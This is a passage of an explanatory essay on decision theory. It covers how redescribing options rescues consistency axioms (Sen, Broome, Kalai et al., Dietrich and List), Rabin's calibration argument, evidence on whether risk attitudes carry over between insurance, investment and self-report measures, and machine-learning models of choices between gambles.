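*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) retells one of these puzzles, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa invented in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. No ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. The diner violates the contraction condition, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any shorter version of that menu that still includes it. She also violates regularity, since adding frog's legs raises her probability of ordering steak from 0 to 1.

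Her behaviour makes sense once we know that she likes steak only when it is well cooked, and that in her experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs. Suppose good steak is worth 10 to her, chicken 6 and bad steak 2. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the restaurant is good, ordering steak has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so she orders chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that chance to 90%, the expected utility of steak rises to 9.2 and she orders it, even though the three values have not changed.

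Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gave a similar example about cake. A guest who is too polite ever to take the largest piece chooses a 60-gram piece over an 80-gram one, but takes the 80-gram piece when the plate also holds a 100-gram piece.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the menu gives the diner information about the steak, but she could state what she wants without mentioning a menu, whereas the guest can't state her rule without referring to the other pieces. A forecaster should therefore expect that a good review of the restaurant could persuade the diner to order steak even with no frog's legs on the menu, but that praise for the cake would not make the guest take the largest piece.

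In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) replied to Sen that such examples depend on descriptions that leave out features crucial to the choice. If we describe each piece by its rank on the plate instead of its weight, the guest takes the next-to-largest piece both times. A utility function that gives 2 to the next-to-largest piece and 1 to any other fits her behaviour. It also predicts that, given pieces of 50, 70, 90 and 110 grams, she will take the 90-gram one.

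Other descriptions fit the same two choices. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner studied the rule of never taking a piece that is larger than all the others. Suppose the plate holds two pieces of 100 grams and one of 60. Under this rule the guest can take a 100-gram piece, because an equally large one remains. If her rule is to take the second-largest size, she takes the 60-gram piece. We can't tell from her two earlier choices which rule she follows, so a forecaster needs to observe more of her choices or have some idea of what she is trying to do.

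Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Neumann's reply does not refute this because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue, an analyst has to know about the guest's manners before she can redescribe the cake. They add that when a person fails a consistency test, the test alone doesn't show whether the person is inconsistent or the analyst hasn't described the options in the way that matters to the person.

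### When the menu becomes part of the option

Redescribing the options has no built-in limit. With three pieces of cake, four menus offer a choice, namely the three pairs and the full plate. A guest could choose from them in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only 6 of these fit a ranking of the pieces, so the claim that she ranks them rules out the other 18. With four pieces, only 24 of 20,736 patterns fit a ranking.

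If we include the menu in the description, one option becomes "the 60-gram piece when the only other piece weighs 80 grams". The three pieces become nine options, each on only one menu. All 24 patterns now fit, because on each menu we can give the piece she took a higher number than the others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that it is then logically impossible to violate the consistency conditions.

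Redescribing the options also removes the utility function's ability to predict choices, which is the emptiness problem. Suppose the guest has taken the larger piece from each of the three pairs. If she has a ranking of the pieces, she will take the 100-gram piece from the full plate. But if the menu is part of the option, the three pieces on the full plate are options she has never faced, and we can't use her earlier choices to predict which one she will take.

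In the limiting case, a utility function assigns 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else she could have done. This function fits anyone, including someone who decides by rolling dice. It doesn't have to be complicated. Given any model that forecasts a person's behaviour, we can assign 1 to the action it forecasts and 0 to the rest, and the resulting utility function forecasts equally well. Translating models into this common form may help someone compare them or apply a general theorem, but all the predictions still come from the original models.

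Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that expected utility can fit any behaviour, and thinks it should. A person's only goal could be to behave exactly as she does, and there is no reason for a general theory of how to pursue one's goals to exclude her. Schwarz considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want a utility function over goods, from which they can derive regularities such as the law of demand. Philosophers usually mean a function that covers everything a person ultimately cares about, and Schwarz agrees that such a model makes no predictions on its own. A forecaster needs the economists' kind of function, even if it has to cover more than goods.

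Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescription often saves an axiom only by leaving it nothing to apply to. The contraction condition compares a menu with a smaller menu inside it, so it holds trivially if no menu is inside any other. They also apply this criticism to Neumann's labels, which seems too harsh. The two-piece plate offers "largest" and "next-to-largest", and the three-piece plate offers both of these and "smallest". If the labels are taken literally, the first menu is inside the second, and the guest takes the next-to-largest piece from both, as the condition requires. She could have violated the condition by taking the largest piece from the two-piece plate.

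### Regret and disappointment in Allais's problem

A redescription can sound convincing but fail when someone works out its consequences. In Allais's problem, many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice but the riskier gamble in the second. A common reply is that getting nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a sure $2,400. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the two choices no longer conflict.

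Baccelli and Mongin object that this reply adds regret to one outcome but leaves it out elsewhere. Their argument is easiest to follow if we number the hundred tickets and call the safer gamble A.

| Tickets | First choice: A | First choice: B | Second choice: A | Second choice: B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–33 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,500 |
| 34 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 35–100 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |

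Regret depends on the difference between what a person won and what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket. Someone who chose A misses out on $100 if one of the first 33 tickets comes up, while someone who chose B misses out on $2,400 if ticket 34 comes up. On the remaining tickets, neither has anything to regret. These regrets are the same in both choices, so they give no reason to switch from A to B. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can produce the switch, but only by assuming that the two gambles use separate draws.

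Disappointment works better because it compares a payoff with the other payoffs of the same gamble. B pays $2,409 on average in the first choice and $825 in the second, so winning nothing is a much bigger letdown in the first. This can explain why people avoid B only in the first choice. But it also makes the value of drawing ticket 34 depend on what the other 99 tickets would have paid. That violates the independence axiom for gambles over money, the axiom that the redescription was supposed to save.

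### Broome's argument about Maurice

The philosopher John Broome used the emptiness problem to attack a popular view of rationality. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, believe that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

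Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down a mountaineering trip, but not if he had turned down Rome. If we count these as two ways of staying at home, his preferences form a consistent ranking:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

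The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking. Broome's argument then runs as follows.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences violate transitivity if he has three options, but not if he has four.
3. If people may always split options in this way, no set of choices can violate transitivity, and the requirement is empty.
4. To give it content, we must either limit which differences create new options, or allow any split but require people to be indifferent between some of the resulting options.
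5. Both remedies depend on judging that it would be irrational to prefer one particular thing to another, and a Humean can't accept that judgement.
6. A moderate Humean must therefore accept that rationality places no limits on the preferences people can act on, which is the extreme view.

Suppose looking like a coward is no reason to care which trip one turned down. Maurice may still distinguish the two ways of staying at home, but the fourth step then requires him to value them equally. His preferences also require staying at home to be better than Rome when he has turned down Rome, and worse than mountaineering when he has turned down mountaineering. Since he prefers Rome to mountaineering, no numbers satisfy all of these conditions, and Maurice is irrational after all.

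A moderate Humean can answer that decision theory takes the description of the options as given. Anyone who lists the options implicitly claims that the list captures everything the person cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, the three-option list is complete and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, that list is incomplete and needs more options, and his preferences may be rational. The two lists can't both be complete, and transitivity constrains his preferences once we settle on one. This is a fair defence of transitivity, but it leaves the choice of list to some other theory, and a forecaster can't make predictions without a list.

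James Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he cares about the difference. Maurice may never have noticed that his preferences go in a circle, in which case the analyst invented the excuse about cowardice. Baccelli and Mongin think such questions can work in simple cases like Sen's, but doubt that someone facing Allais's problem would recognise the analyst's division of the outcomes as her own.

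Schwarz rejects Broome's limits for a different reason. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two things, but someone prefers one of them anyway and would pay to get it. One of Broome's principles would treat the two as the same outcome, so the person's utility function would have to give them the same value. Schwarz thinks it is more useful to say that the person has an irrational desire and acts sensibly on it. A forecaster has good reason to agree, because that utility function would not predict the payment.

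To predict Maurice's choice, we need to know whether he has the fear, not whether it is rational. If he mainly minds what others think, we should expect him to stay at home when he can turn down the mountaineering trip without anyone knowing. The four-option list therefore suggests a new test of this explanation, which would fail if he went on the trip anyway.

### Counting the rankings a person needs

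Kalai and colleagues limit redescription by counting the rankings needed to explain a person's choices. A set of rankings explains her choices if everything she chooses is the best available option according to at least one of them. The more rankings an explanation needs, the less informative it is. The diner needs two, one that puts steak above chicken when the menu includes frog's legs and one that puts chicken above steak when it doesn't.

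They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Let b be an option that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option. In the ranking that puts the missing option first, b is the best of those that remain.

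Two rankings can therefore explain all 24 ways of choosing among three pieces of cake, so we learn little about a diner from finding that two are enough. The number of rankings needed becomes informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. If two rankings can explain someone's choices from every possible menu drawn from a hundred dishes, those choices are very far from arbitrary.

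But the number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices doesn't show how simple the explanation is. If someone always takes the second-largest piece, explaining her choices takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is 7 for a hundred pieces. With Neumann's labels, it takes one. When there are many candidates, explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale takes almost as many rankings as explaining those of someone who chooses arbitrarily, although the voter's rule fits in one sentence. Kalai and colleagues call their method crude and intend it mainly for cases where the analyst knows nothing except the choices. If they knew that a guest was worried about seeming greedy, they would redescribe the options instead.

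To predict a choice from a new menu, a forecaster also has to know which ranking applies. Suppose a restaurant offers chicken, steak and fried snails. The diner's two rankings put chicken and steak in opposite orders, and the rankings alone don't determine which one she will use. If the explanation based on restaurant quality is right, she will probably order steak if she thinks that only good restaurants serve snails.

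### Letting context change which properties matter

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe options by their properties and assume that a person considers only some of those properties. Their model specifies which properties motivate the person in each context, and it uses a single ranking of bundles of properties that is the same in every context. The person chooses the option whose motivating properties form the highest-ranked bundle.

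One of their characters, Weak-willed William, is choosing a fruit at a dinner party. He cares about size and politeness, which here means not taking the last fruit of its kind. He ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and prefers larger fruit within each group. But when the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness and consider only size.

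Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana. The table shows what William considers about each fruit before and after his host adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Fruit | Without the pear | With the pear |
|---|---|---|
| Small apple (two available) | Small, polite | Small |
| Big banana (one available) | Big | Big |
| Small chocolate-covered pear | Not available | Small |
| William's choice | An apple | The banana |

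No ranking of the fruits fits both choices, because the pear makes William switch from an apple to the banana without taking the pear. Dietrich and List's model fits both, and also predicts what he will do with fruits he has never been offered. If a basket holds two small plums and one big orange, with no chocolate, he will take a plum, because the basket offers the same combinations of size and politeness as the old one. A ranking of apples and bananas can't predict this choice, since it doesn't include plums or oranges.

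Predicting choices in a new kind of context requires a stronger assumption. If a forecaster has seen William choose only in quiet rooms, she can apply the model to a party with music by assuming that music doesn't affect which properties he considers. Dietrich and List prove that such predictions are accurate if the model can be extended to the new contexts without adding a feature that changes what motivates him. If wine also makes William forget his manners, and he drank none at the dinners in the data, the model will wrongly predict that he will be polite after a few glasses. Latent factors cause the same problem for a fitted preference model.

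The choices also leave some doubt about how context affects William. Chocolate may stop him from thinking about politeness, or he may think about it and decide that manners don't matter when there is chocolate. Dietrich and List show that any model of the first kind can be replaced with one of the second that fits the same choices. Two explanations that fit the same past choices may still predict different new ones. To decide between explanations, Dietrich and List suggest preferring those with fewer properties and using other evidence, such as people's reports of what they considered.

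If the list of properties is too permissive, their framework can fit any behaviour and so predict nothing, just as a utility function can. Including the property "being this apple in this basket" would have this effect. They therefore treat the list as a hypothesis about what could plausibly matter to the person. It can include relations between options, such as dominating other options on the menu, which they use to represent the attraction effect.

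Dietrich and List compare stubborn redescription to an episode in astronomy. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, some scholars, including Urbain Le Verrier, proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. But Le Verrier had earlier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus the same way, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. Proposing an unseen planet to save the theory was reasonable in both cases, because astronomers could look for it. Similarly, an analyst who explains a guest's choice by her politeness should be able to say which of her other choices it will affect.

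### Which descriptions help a forecaster

A description is useful for prediction only if the same options or properties come up again in new decisions. In the example with three pieces of cake and four menus, each piece appears on three menus when we describe it by weight. If we include the menu in the description, we get nine options that each appear only once. If we label the pieces by rank, "largest" and "next-to-largest" appear on all four menus. Analysts can propose such labels or have an algorithm learn them from data.

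A utility function over the nine options exists for every possible guest, so knowing that one exists doesn't help us predict what she will do next. A function over weights makes wrong predictions for the polite guest. A function over ranks fits her choices and still rules out most of the ways she could have chosen. Redescribing the options therefore guarantees that a person has a utility function, but not that it helps to predict her choices.

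## Whether one attitude to risk carries over between kinds of decision

People face risk when they buy insurance, invest their savings or choose a job, so their aversion to risk could plausibly carry over from one decision to the next. Economists often summarize this aversion in one number, such as the r fitted to Holt and Laury's lotteries. *How General Are Risk Preferences* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) explains that researchers in several fields routinely estimate that number in one setting and use it in models of another. There is now a good deal of evidence on how well this works.

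### From a $100 bet to a $1,000 bet

Many people would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $100 or win them $110. Expected utility theory explains the refusal by diminishing marginal utility: an extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer she is. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that this explanation has absurd consequences. If someone who maximises the expected utility of her wealth refuses the toss at every wealth level, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

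A proof needs to assume only that her utility function u rises with wealth and that no dollar adds more utility than the one before it. Let w be her current wealth, and let h = u(w) − u(w − 100) be the utility of her last $100.

1. She refuses the toss at w, so the $110 she could win is worth no more than the $100 she could lose. The first $110 of gains is therefore worth at most h.
2. She would also refuse at w + 110, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below that point. Those are the last 100 of the first 110 dollars, and the later dollars are worth no more than the earlier ones, so together they are worth at most 100/110 of the first $110. The second $110 is therefore worth at most (10/11)h.
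3. By the same reasoning, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. Even an infinite gain is worth at most h(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11h.
4. Dollars become more valuable as she loses money. The first $110 of losses is worth at least 1.1h. She would refuse the toss at w − 110 too, so the $100 below that point is worth at least as much as the $110 above it, and the $110 below it is worth at least 1.1 times as much. Each further $110 is again worth at least 1.1 times the one before.
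5. A loss of $990 covers nine of these steps, so it costs her at least h(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) = 14.9h.

Losing $1,000 therefore costs her more than 14.9h, while no gain is worth more than 11h, and she refuses.

The conclusion is so extreme because a small fall in the value of money compounds. Rabin calculates that if someone always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, the 880th dollar above her current wealth is worth at most 1/2,000 as much to her as a dollar when she is $10 poorer. Similarly, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 must turn down an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any sum.

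Suppose she has $300,000 and the power formula applies to her total wealth. She would be indifferent to the $100 toss only if r were about 270. If r were 1, she would value the toss at $4.98, two cents less than its average gain of $5, and would accept it. A value of r that gives sensible predictions about large sums therefore predicts almost no caution about small ones. Holt and Laury could explain caution about small sums with a much lower r only because they applied the formula to the payoffs alone.

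The economist Paul Samuelson had come close to this result in 1963. He described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Samuelson proved that if an expected utility maximiser refuses one such bet over a wide enough range of wealth, he should also refuse a hundred of them together. But a hundred of these bets win $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything. Samuelson suspected that people find the hundred bets attractive because they wrongly ignore tiny probabilities. Rabin thinks that they are right to ignore them here, and that the theory is wrong about why people refuse the single bet.

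### Objections to Rabin's assumptions

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that she would refuse the bet at every wealth level, which nobody has observed. If she refuses the $100 toss only while her wealth is within $1,000 of its present level, the same steps show that she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,200, which is cautious but not absurd. For wider ranges, Rabin shows that someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. To avoid such results, a critic has to say that a modest rise in wealth would make her accept the small bet, and it is hard to see why it would.

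James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj made a different objection, that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income (summarised in Schechter, 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). If a person judges each bet by what it adds to or takes from her income, refusing the toss restricts her utility function only between a loss of $100 and a gain of $110. Step 2 then fails, because becoming $110 richer no longer moves her to a different point on the curve. This is a good defence of expected utility, but it gives up the single function of wealth that connected her decisions. A forecaster would also need to know what she counts as income, which might be the bet alone, a day's earnings or a year's.

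Rabin's explanation is loss aversion. Suppose a person counts each dollar lost as 2.25 dollars and each dollar gained as one. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would refuse even if the gain were $200, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500. She also accepts Samuelson's hundred bets as a package, because she almost certainly won't lose money overall. But Rabin adds that people tend to consider risks one at a time, so she might refuse the same bet on each of a hundred days. A forecaster therefore needs to know how she groups her choices as well as how much she dislikes losses.

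Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general theories that do without expected utility, so abandoning it does not by itself avoid them. However, Rabin considers expected utility adequate for many purposes, including large-stakes insurance, and his result doesn't show that a parameter fitted to some large risks will fail for others.

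### Deductibles for a house and a car

Insurance records let us test this using choices with real money and similar stakes. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays herself, and a lower deductible comes with a higher premium. If we know how likely she is to make a claim, we can use her choice of deductible to estimate a range for her risk aversion.

Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making one claim on its home insurance and pays $40 to lower the deductible from $1,000 to $500. The lower deductible saves only $25 on average, so the household must be risk-averse. Under the exponential formula, this choice requires the parameter a to be above 0.00066. The same household has a 4% chance of making a claim on its car insurance and declines to pay $30 for the same reduction. That choice requires a to be below 0.00057, so no single value fits both. Rabin's problem also appears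 here, since anyone with a above 0.00066 would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,050 or winning any sum, however large.

In 2011, Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum compared households' choices of deductibles in three lines of home and car insurance, and rejected the hypothesis that each household was equally risk averse in all three. Many households appeared more cautious about their homes than about their cars. Since these products are very similar, the result gives reason to doubt that a risk parameter estimated from one kind of decision will predict choices in less similar ones.

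But the test assumed that households maximise expected utility and know their chances of making a claim. If the household in the example simply adds up costs, it will pay the $40 for its home insurance if it gives a 5% chance a weight of 8% or more, and decline to pay the $30 for its car insurance if it gives a 4% chance a weight below 6%. The two choices are then consistent, because the larger probability gets the larger weight.

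Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, used this idea on a larger sample of 4,170 households. For 3,629 of them, one coefficient of risk aversion and three distorted claim probabilities could explain all three choices of deductible. A model with linear utility and probability weights that rise with the probability of a claim fitted about four in five of those households. Expected utility with the estimated claim probabilities fitted only two in five. Nearly half needed distorted probabilities, while fewer than one in 20 needed curved utility. For small probabilities, the weights were well above the true values.

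Some stability therefore returns with a different parameter, partly because the new model is more permissive. Each household can have its own weighting function, observed at only three points. Barseghyan and colleagues found that the model still did better after they allowed for this flexibility. But when they gave every household the same function, it explained all three choices for only about one in five of the households whose choices fitted rising weights. The data also can't show whether people overweight small probabilities or overestimate their chances of making a claim. Informing customers about claim rates would change their choices only if they had overestimated those chances.

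### Six decisions by the same employees

Einav and colleagues tested whether people who take more risk than their peers in one decision also do so in others. This is less demanding than requiring each person's risk aversion to be exactly constant. They studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, which introduced new benefits in 2004. The employees chose health, prescription drug and dental insurance, cover for short-term and long-term disability, and how to invest their 401(k) retirement savings. Within each domain the options differed almost entirely in financial risk, so the researchers could rank them from safest to riskiest. Family deductibles for health insurance, for example, ranged from zero to $3,000.

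Every pair of decisions was positively correlated, with an average correlation between 0.16 and 0.26 depending on the method. In one model, the correlation was 0.77 between the two kinds of disability cover and 0.55 between health and drug insurance, but only 0.29 between health insurance and short-term disability cover. The 401(k) decision had a correlation of 0.07 or less with every insurance decision.

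To judge whether these correlations were large, Einav and colleagues compared them with what demographic data can predict, including age, sex, race, wage and years at the company. The table gives the share of the variation in each decision that each kind of information explained. The middle column leaves out the most closely related decision, such as drug insurance when predicting health insurance.

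| Decision predicted | All other decisions | Without the closest one | Demographics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Prescription drugs | 24.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Dental | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Short-term disability | 37.4% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Long-term disability | 36.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 401(k) investments | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

An employee's other choices predicted each insurance choice at least four times as well as demographics did. Much of this advantage came from the most closely related decision, although the remaining choices still predicted better than demographics. Demographics predicted the 401(k) choice about ten times as well as all five insurance choices together did.

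Some of the correlation could come from expected illness, which gives an employee reason to buy more cover for both health and drugs. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims, the average correlation in one model fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. The way the choices were presented may matter more. Employees chose all their insurance on one worksheet during one enrolment period, which makes the comparison cleaner but also means that habits such as ticking the fullest cover can look like a general dislike of risk. More than a quarter of employees chose the safest option in all five insurance domains.

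Einav and colleagues also tested whether one risk-aversion parameter could explain all of an employee's choices. In their model, an employee with wealth w who pays a premium p and then has out-of-pocket costs c gets the utility

u(w − λc − p),

where λ takes a different value in each domain but is the same for every employee. If λ is 0.5, people choose as if they expected to pay half the actual costs. The number can also absorb the effects of framing, time horizon and anything else that shifts everyone's choices in that domain. Einav and colleagues picked the values of λ that let a single parameter fit as many employees as possible.

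Just over 30% of employees then fitted one parameter across all six decisions. When Einav and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for all six, the share fell to 8% or less. Letting λ differ from 1 only for the 401(k) raised the share to 28%, so most of the mismatch in levels was between insurance and investment. About 5% of employees would fit any version of the model because they chose the safest option in every domain, which a high enough level of risk aversion always explains. For the five insurance decisions alone, 38% fitted one parameter, but 26% would have fitted just because they always chose the safest option.

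For health, drug and disability insurance, the best values of λ were between 0.42 and 0.55, as if employees underestimated their costs. Households buying home and car insurance seemed to do the opposite, overweighting their chances of a claim. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but using an adjustment from one kind of insurance to forecast choices about another is clearly risky.

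### Why rankings can carry over when levels do not

Suppose each employee has a caution score, and each domain multiplies all the scores by a single factor, which is 1 for dental insurance and 3 for health insurance. Employees with scores of 1, 2 and 3 for dental insurance then have scores of 3, 6 and 9 for health insurance. A forecaster who uses the dental scores to predict health insurance choices will underestimate everyone's caution but still correctly identify the most cautious employee.

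That ranking is useful if she can also learn what share of employees choose a given option in the new domain. If she knows that a third choose the fullest health cover, she can predict which third. Without any data on health choices, she can't tell whether a third of them will choose it or nearly all of them. Einav and colleagues found their values of λ from choices in all six domains, so the 30% figure measures how well one parameter fits known choices, not how well it would predict choices in a seventh domain.

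People's ranking by caution stays the same across domains only if each domain affects everyone in much the same way. If a form reminds all employees of large medical bills, they may all become more cautious and keep the same ranking. But a 401(k) decision also depends on how much a person knows about investing and how soon she will retire, and these differ between employees. Einav and colleagues found a slightly closer link between health insurance and 401(k) choices among people who seemed more financially experienced. The correlation was 0.08 for employees earning more than $72,000 and 0.03 for those earning less than $36,000. Even 0.08 is too low to be much use in predicting one choice from the other.

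A low correlation between choices in two domains doesn't prove that people rank differently by caution in each, because a choice between a few options reveals little about where a person ranks. For example, 100 employees might have exactly the same order of caution in two domains, each with one safe and one risky option. If the safe option is so cheap in the first domain that only the least cautious employee rejects it, and so expensive in the second that only the most cautious employee buys it, the correlation between the two sets of choices is 0.01. Einav and colleagues therefore argue that a correlation of 1 is the wrong standard. Even within health insurance, employees' choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the company redesigned its plans, had a correlation of only 0.20.

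### Lotteries, self-ratings and habits

Psychologists have tested whether attitudes to risk carry over beyond financial decisions such as insurance and investment. To measure these attitudes, they may ask people how willing they are to take risks, ask how often they do something risky such as smoking, or observe their choices in a task such as a series of lotteries.

In two studies from 2017, a large group of people completed many of these measures. According to a press release from Universität Basel, the main result from more than 1,500 participants was a general factor of risk preference that stays stable over time, much like the general factor in intelligence tests, although a person's willingness to take risks can also vary between domains. Renato Frey and colleagues found this general factor mainly in what people said about themselves and their habits. Those answers correlated only weakly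 with behaviour in the tasks.

Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six of the behavioural tasks and found little consistency between them in levels of risk-taking, rankings of people, or fitted parameters from prospect theory. Participants also used different strategies in different tasks, which led Pedroni and colleagues to suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when someone measures them. In *Econographics*, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues used a survey with real payments to measure 21 kinds of economic behaviour in 1,000 Americans. The behaviours formed six clusters, and the measures of risk attitude fell into more than one of them.

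*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, is the largest synthesis. To study how far measures of risk preference agree, they combined data on 356 measures from more than 460,000 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two self-ratings, even though some concerned health and others money or driving. It was only 0.20 between two behavioural tasks, even though nearly all the tasks involved money. Between different types of measure, the average ranged from 0.15 for tasks and self-ratings down to 0.02 for tasks and habits.

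Risky habits depend on more than a taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that car owners have more opportunity to drive dangerously, and that addiction may explain some drinking. A model that treats every risky habit as a sign of the same preference would therefore attribute some behavior to people's tastes when it results from their circumstances.

These low correlations are compatible with a general factor. If ten self-ratings have an average correlation of 0.41, most of the noise cancels when we add them up, and the total has a reliability of about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's totals can be very stable even though each answer predicts the others poorly. But if each self-rating has a correlation of 0.15 with a lottery task, the total has a correlation of only 0.22 with that task and explains about 5% of the variation in it.

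### How much of the disagreement is measurement error

A defender of a single attitude to risk can blame the low correlations on bad measurement. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that isn't random error. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate it at 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for habits and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. If three quarters of the variation in task scores is random error, two tasks will correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing.

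There is a standard correction. Random errors add to the variation in each measure but not to what the two measures share, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. For two behavioural tasks, this is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. Applying the same rough correction to the other averages gives the following results.

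| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two habits | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Task and self-rating | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and habit | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Task and habit | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Measurement error could thus explain most of the disagreement among behavioural tasks, but it can't explain why their results differ so much from self-ratings. It hardly affects the comparisons between habits and the other measures.

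The 0.80 estimate is very uncertain. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of tasks between 0.17 and 0.34, which gives corrected correlations between 1.18 and 0.59. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the lower reliability can't be right for these pairs if the formula's assumptions hold. The formula assumes that errors in different tasks are unrelated, but someone who is tired or confused may do several tasks carelessly in the same way, which would make the corrected figure too high. Even a true correlation of 0.80 might reflect something other than risk aversion, such as skill with numbers or the shortcuts that Oprea described.

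Bagaïni and colleagues conclude, apparently to the contrary, that poor reliability is not the main reason why measures of risk preference disagree. They tested which characteristics of a pair of measures predict how well the two agree, and found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether the measures concerned the same domain explained 11.2%, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%.

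Both results can be correct because the two calculations measure different things. The correction estimates how much a given pair of measures would agree if neither contained any noise, while the analysis of variation shows whether more reliable pairs also agree more. Self-ratings and habits are fairly reliable, but they agree with each other less than two unreliable tasks do. Reliability is therefore a poor guide to agreement across all the pairs, although noise still lowers the correlation between any two tasks.

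A forecaster can reduce the noise by measuring the same person repeatedly. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.80 and each has a reliability of 0.25, averaging ten independent repetitions of the first task raises its reliability to 0.77. Its correlation with a single attempt at the second task rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Unlimited repetitions could raise it to at most 0.40, because the single attempt at the second task is still noisy. But repeating choices between lotteries will barely help to predict drinking or dangerous driving, since the correlation between tasks and habits is only 0.05 even when corrected for noise.

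## Models that let value depend on context

A researcher can try to build the effects of context into the model instead of averaging them out. This used to mean guessing a formula, as Tversky and Simonson did. With data on thousands of different decisions, a computer can now search for one. The improvement in prediction shows how much accuracy was lost by assuming that value doesn't depend on context, at least for the kinds of context recorded in the data.

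### A ladder of models for 9,831 pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They then fitted a series of neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that a computer adjusts to reduce prediction error. Each network was less constrained than the one before.

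The first model had to follow expected utility, but could learn any smooth utility function. The second could also learn a function that turns probabilities into weights, as in prospect theory. A third could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but still had to assign each gamble its own value, independent of the other gamble. The last took both gambles as input and predicted the share of people choosing each, without assigning either a separate value. Peterson and colleagues fitted each model to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table also includes a mixture model they built afterwards.

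| Model | What it learns | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---:|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture | Two of each, combined according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Any smooth function of both gambles | 84.81% |

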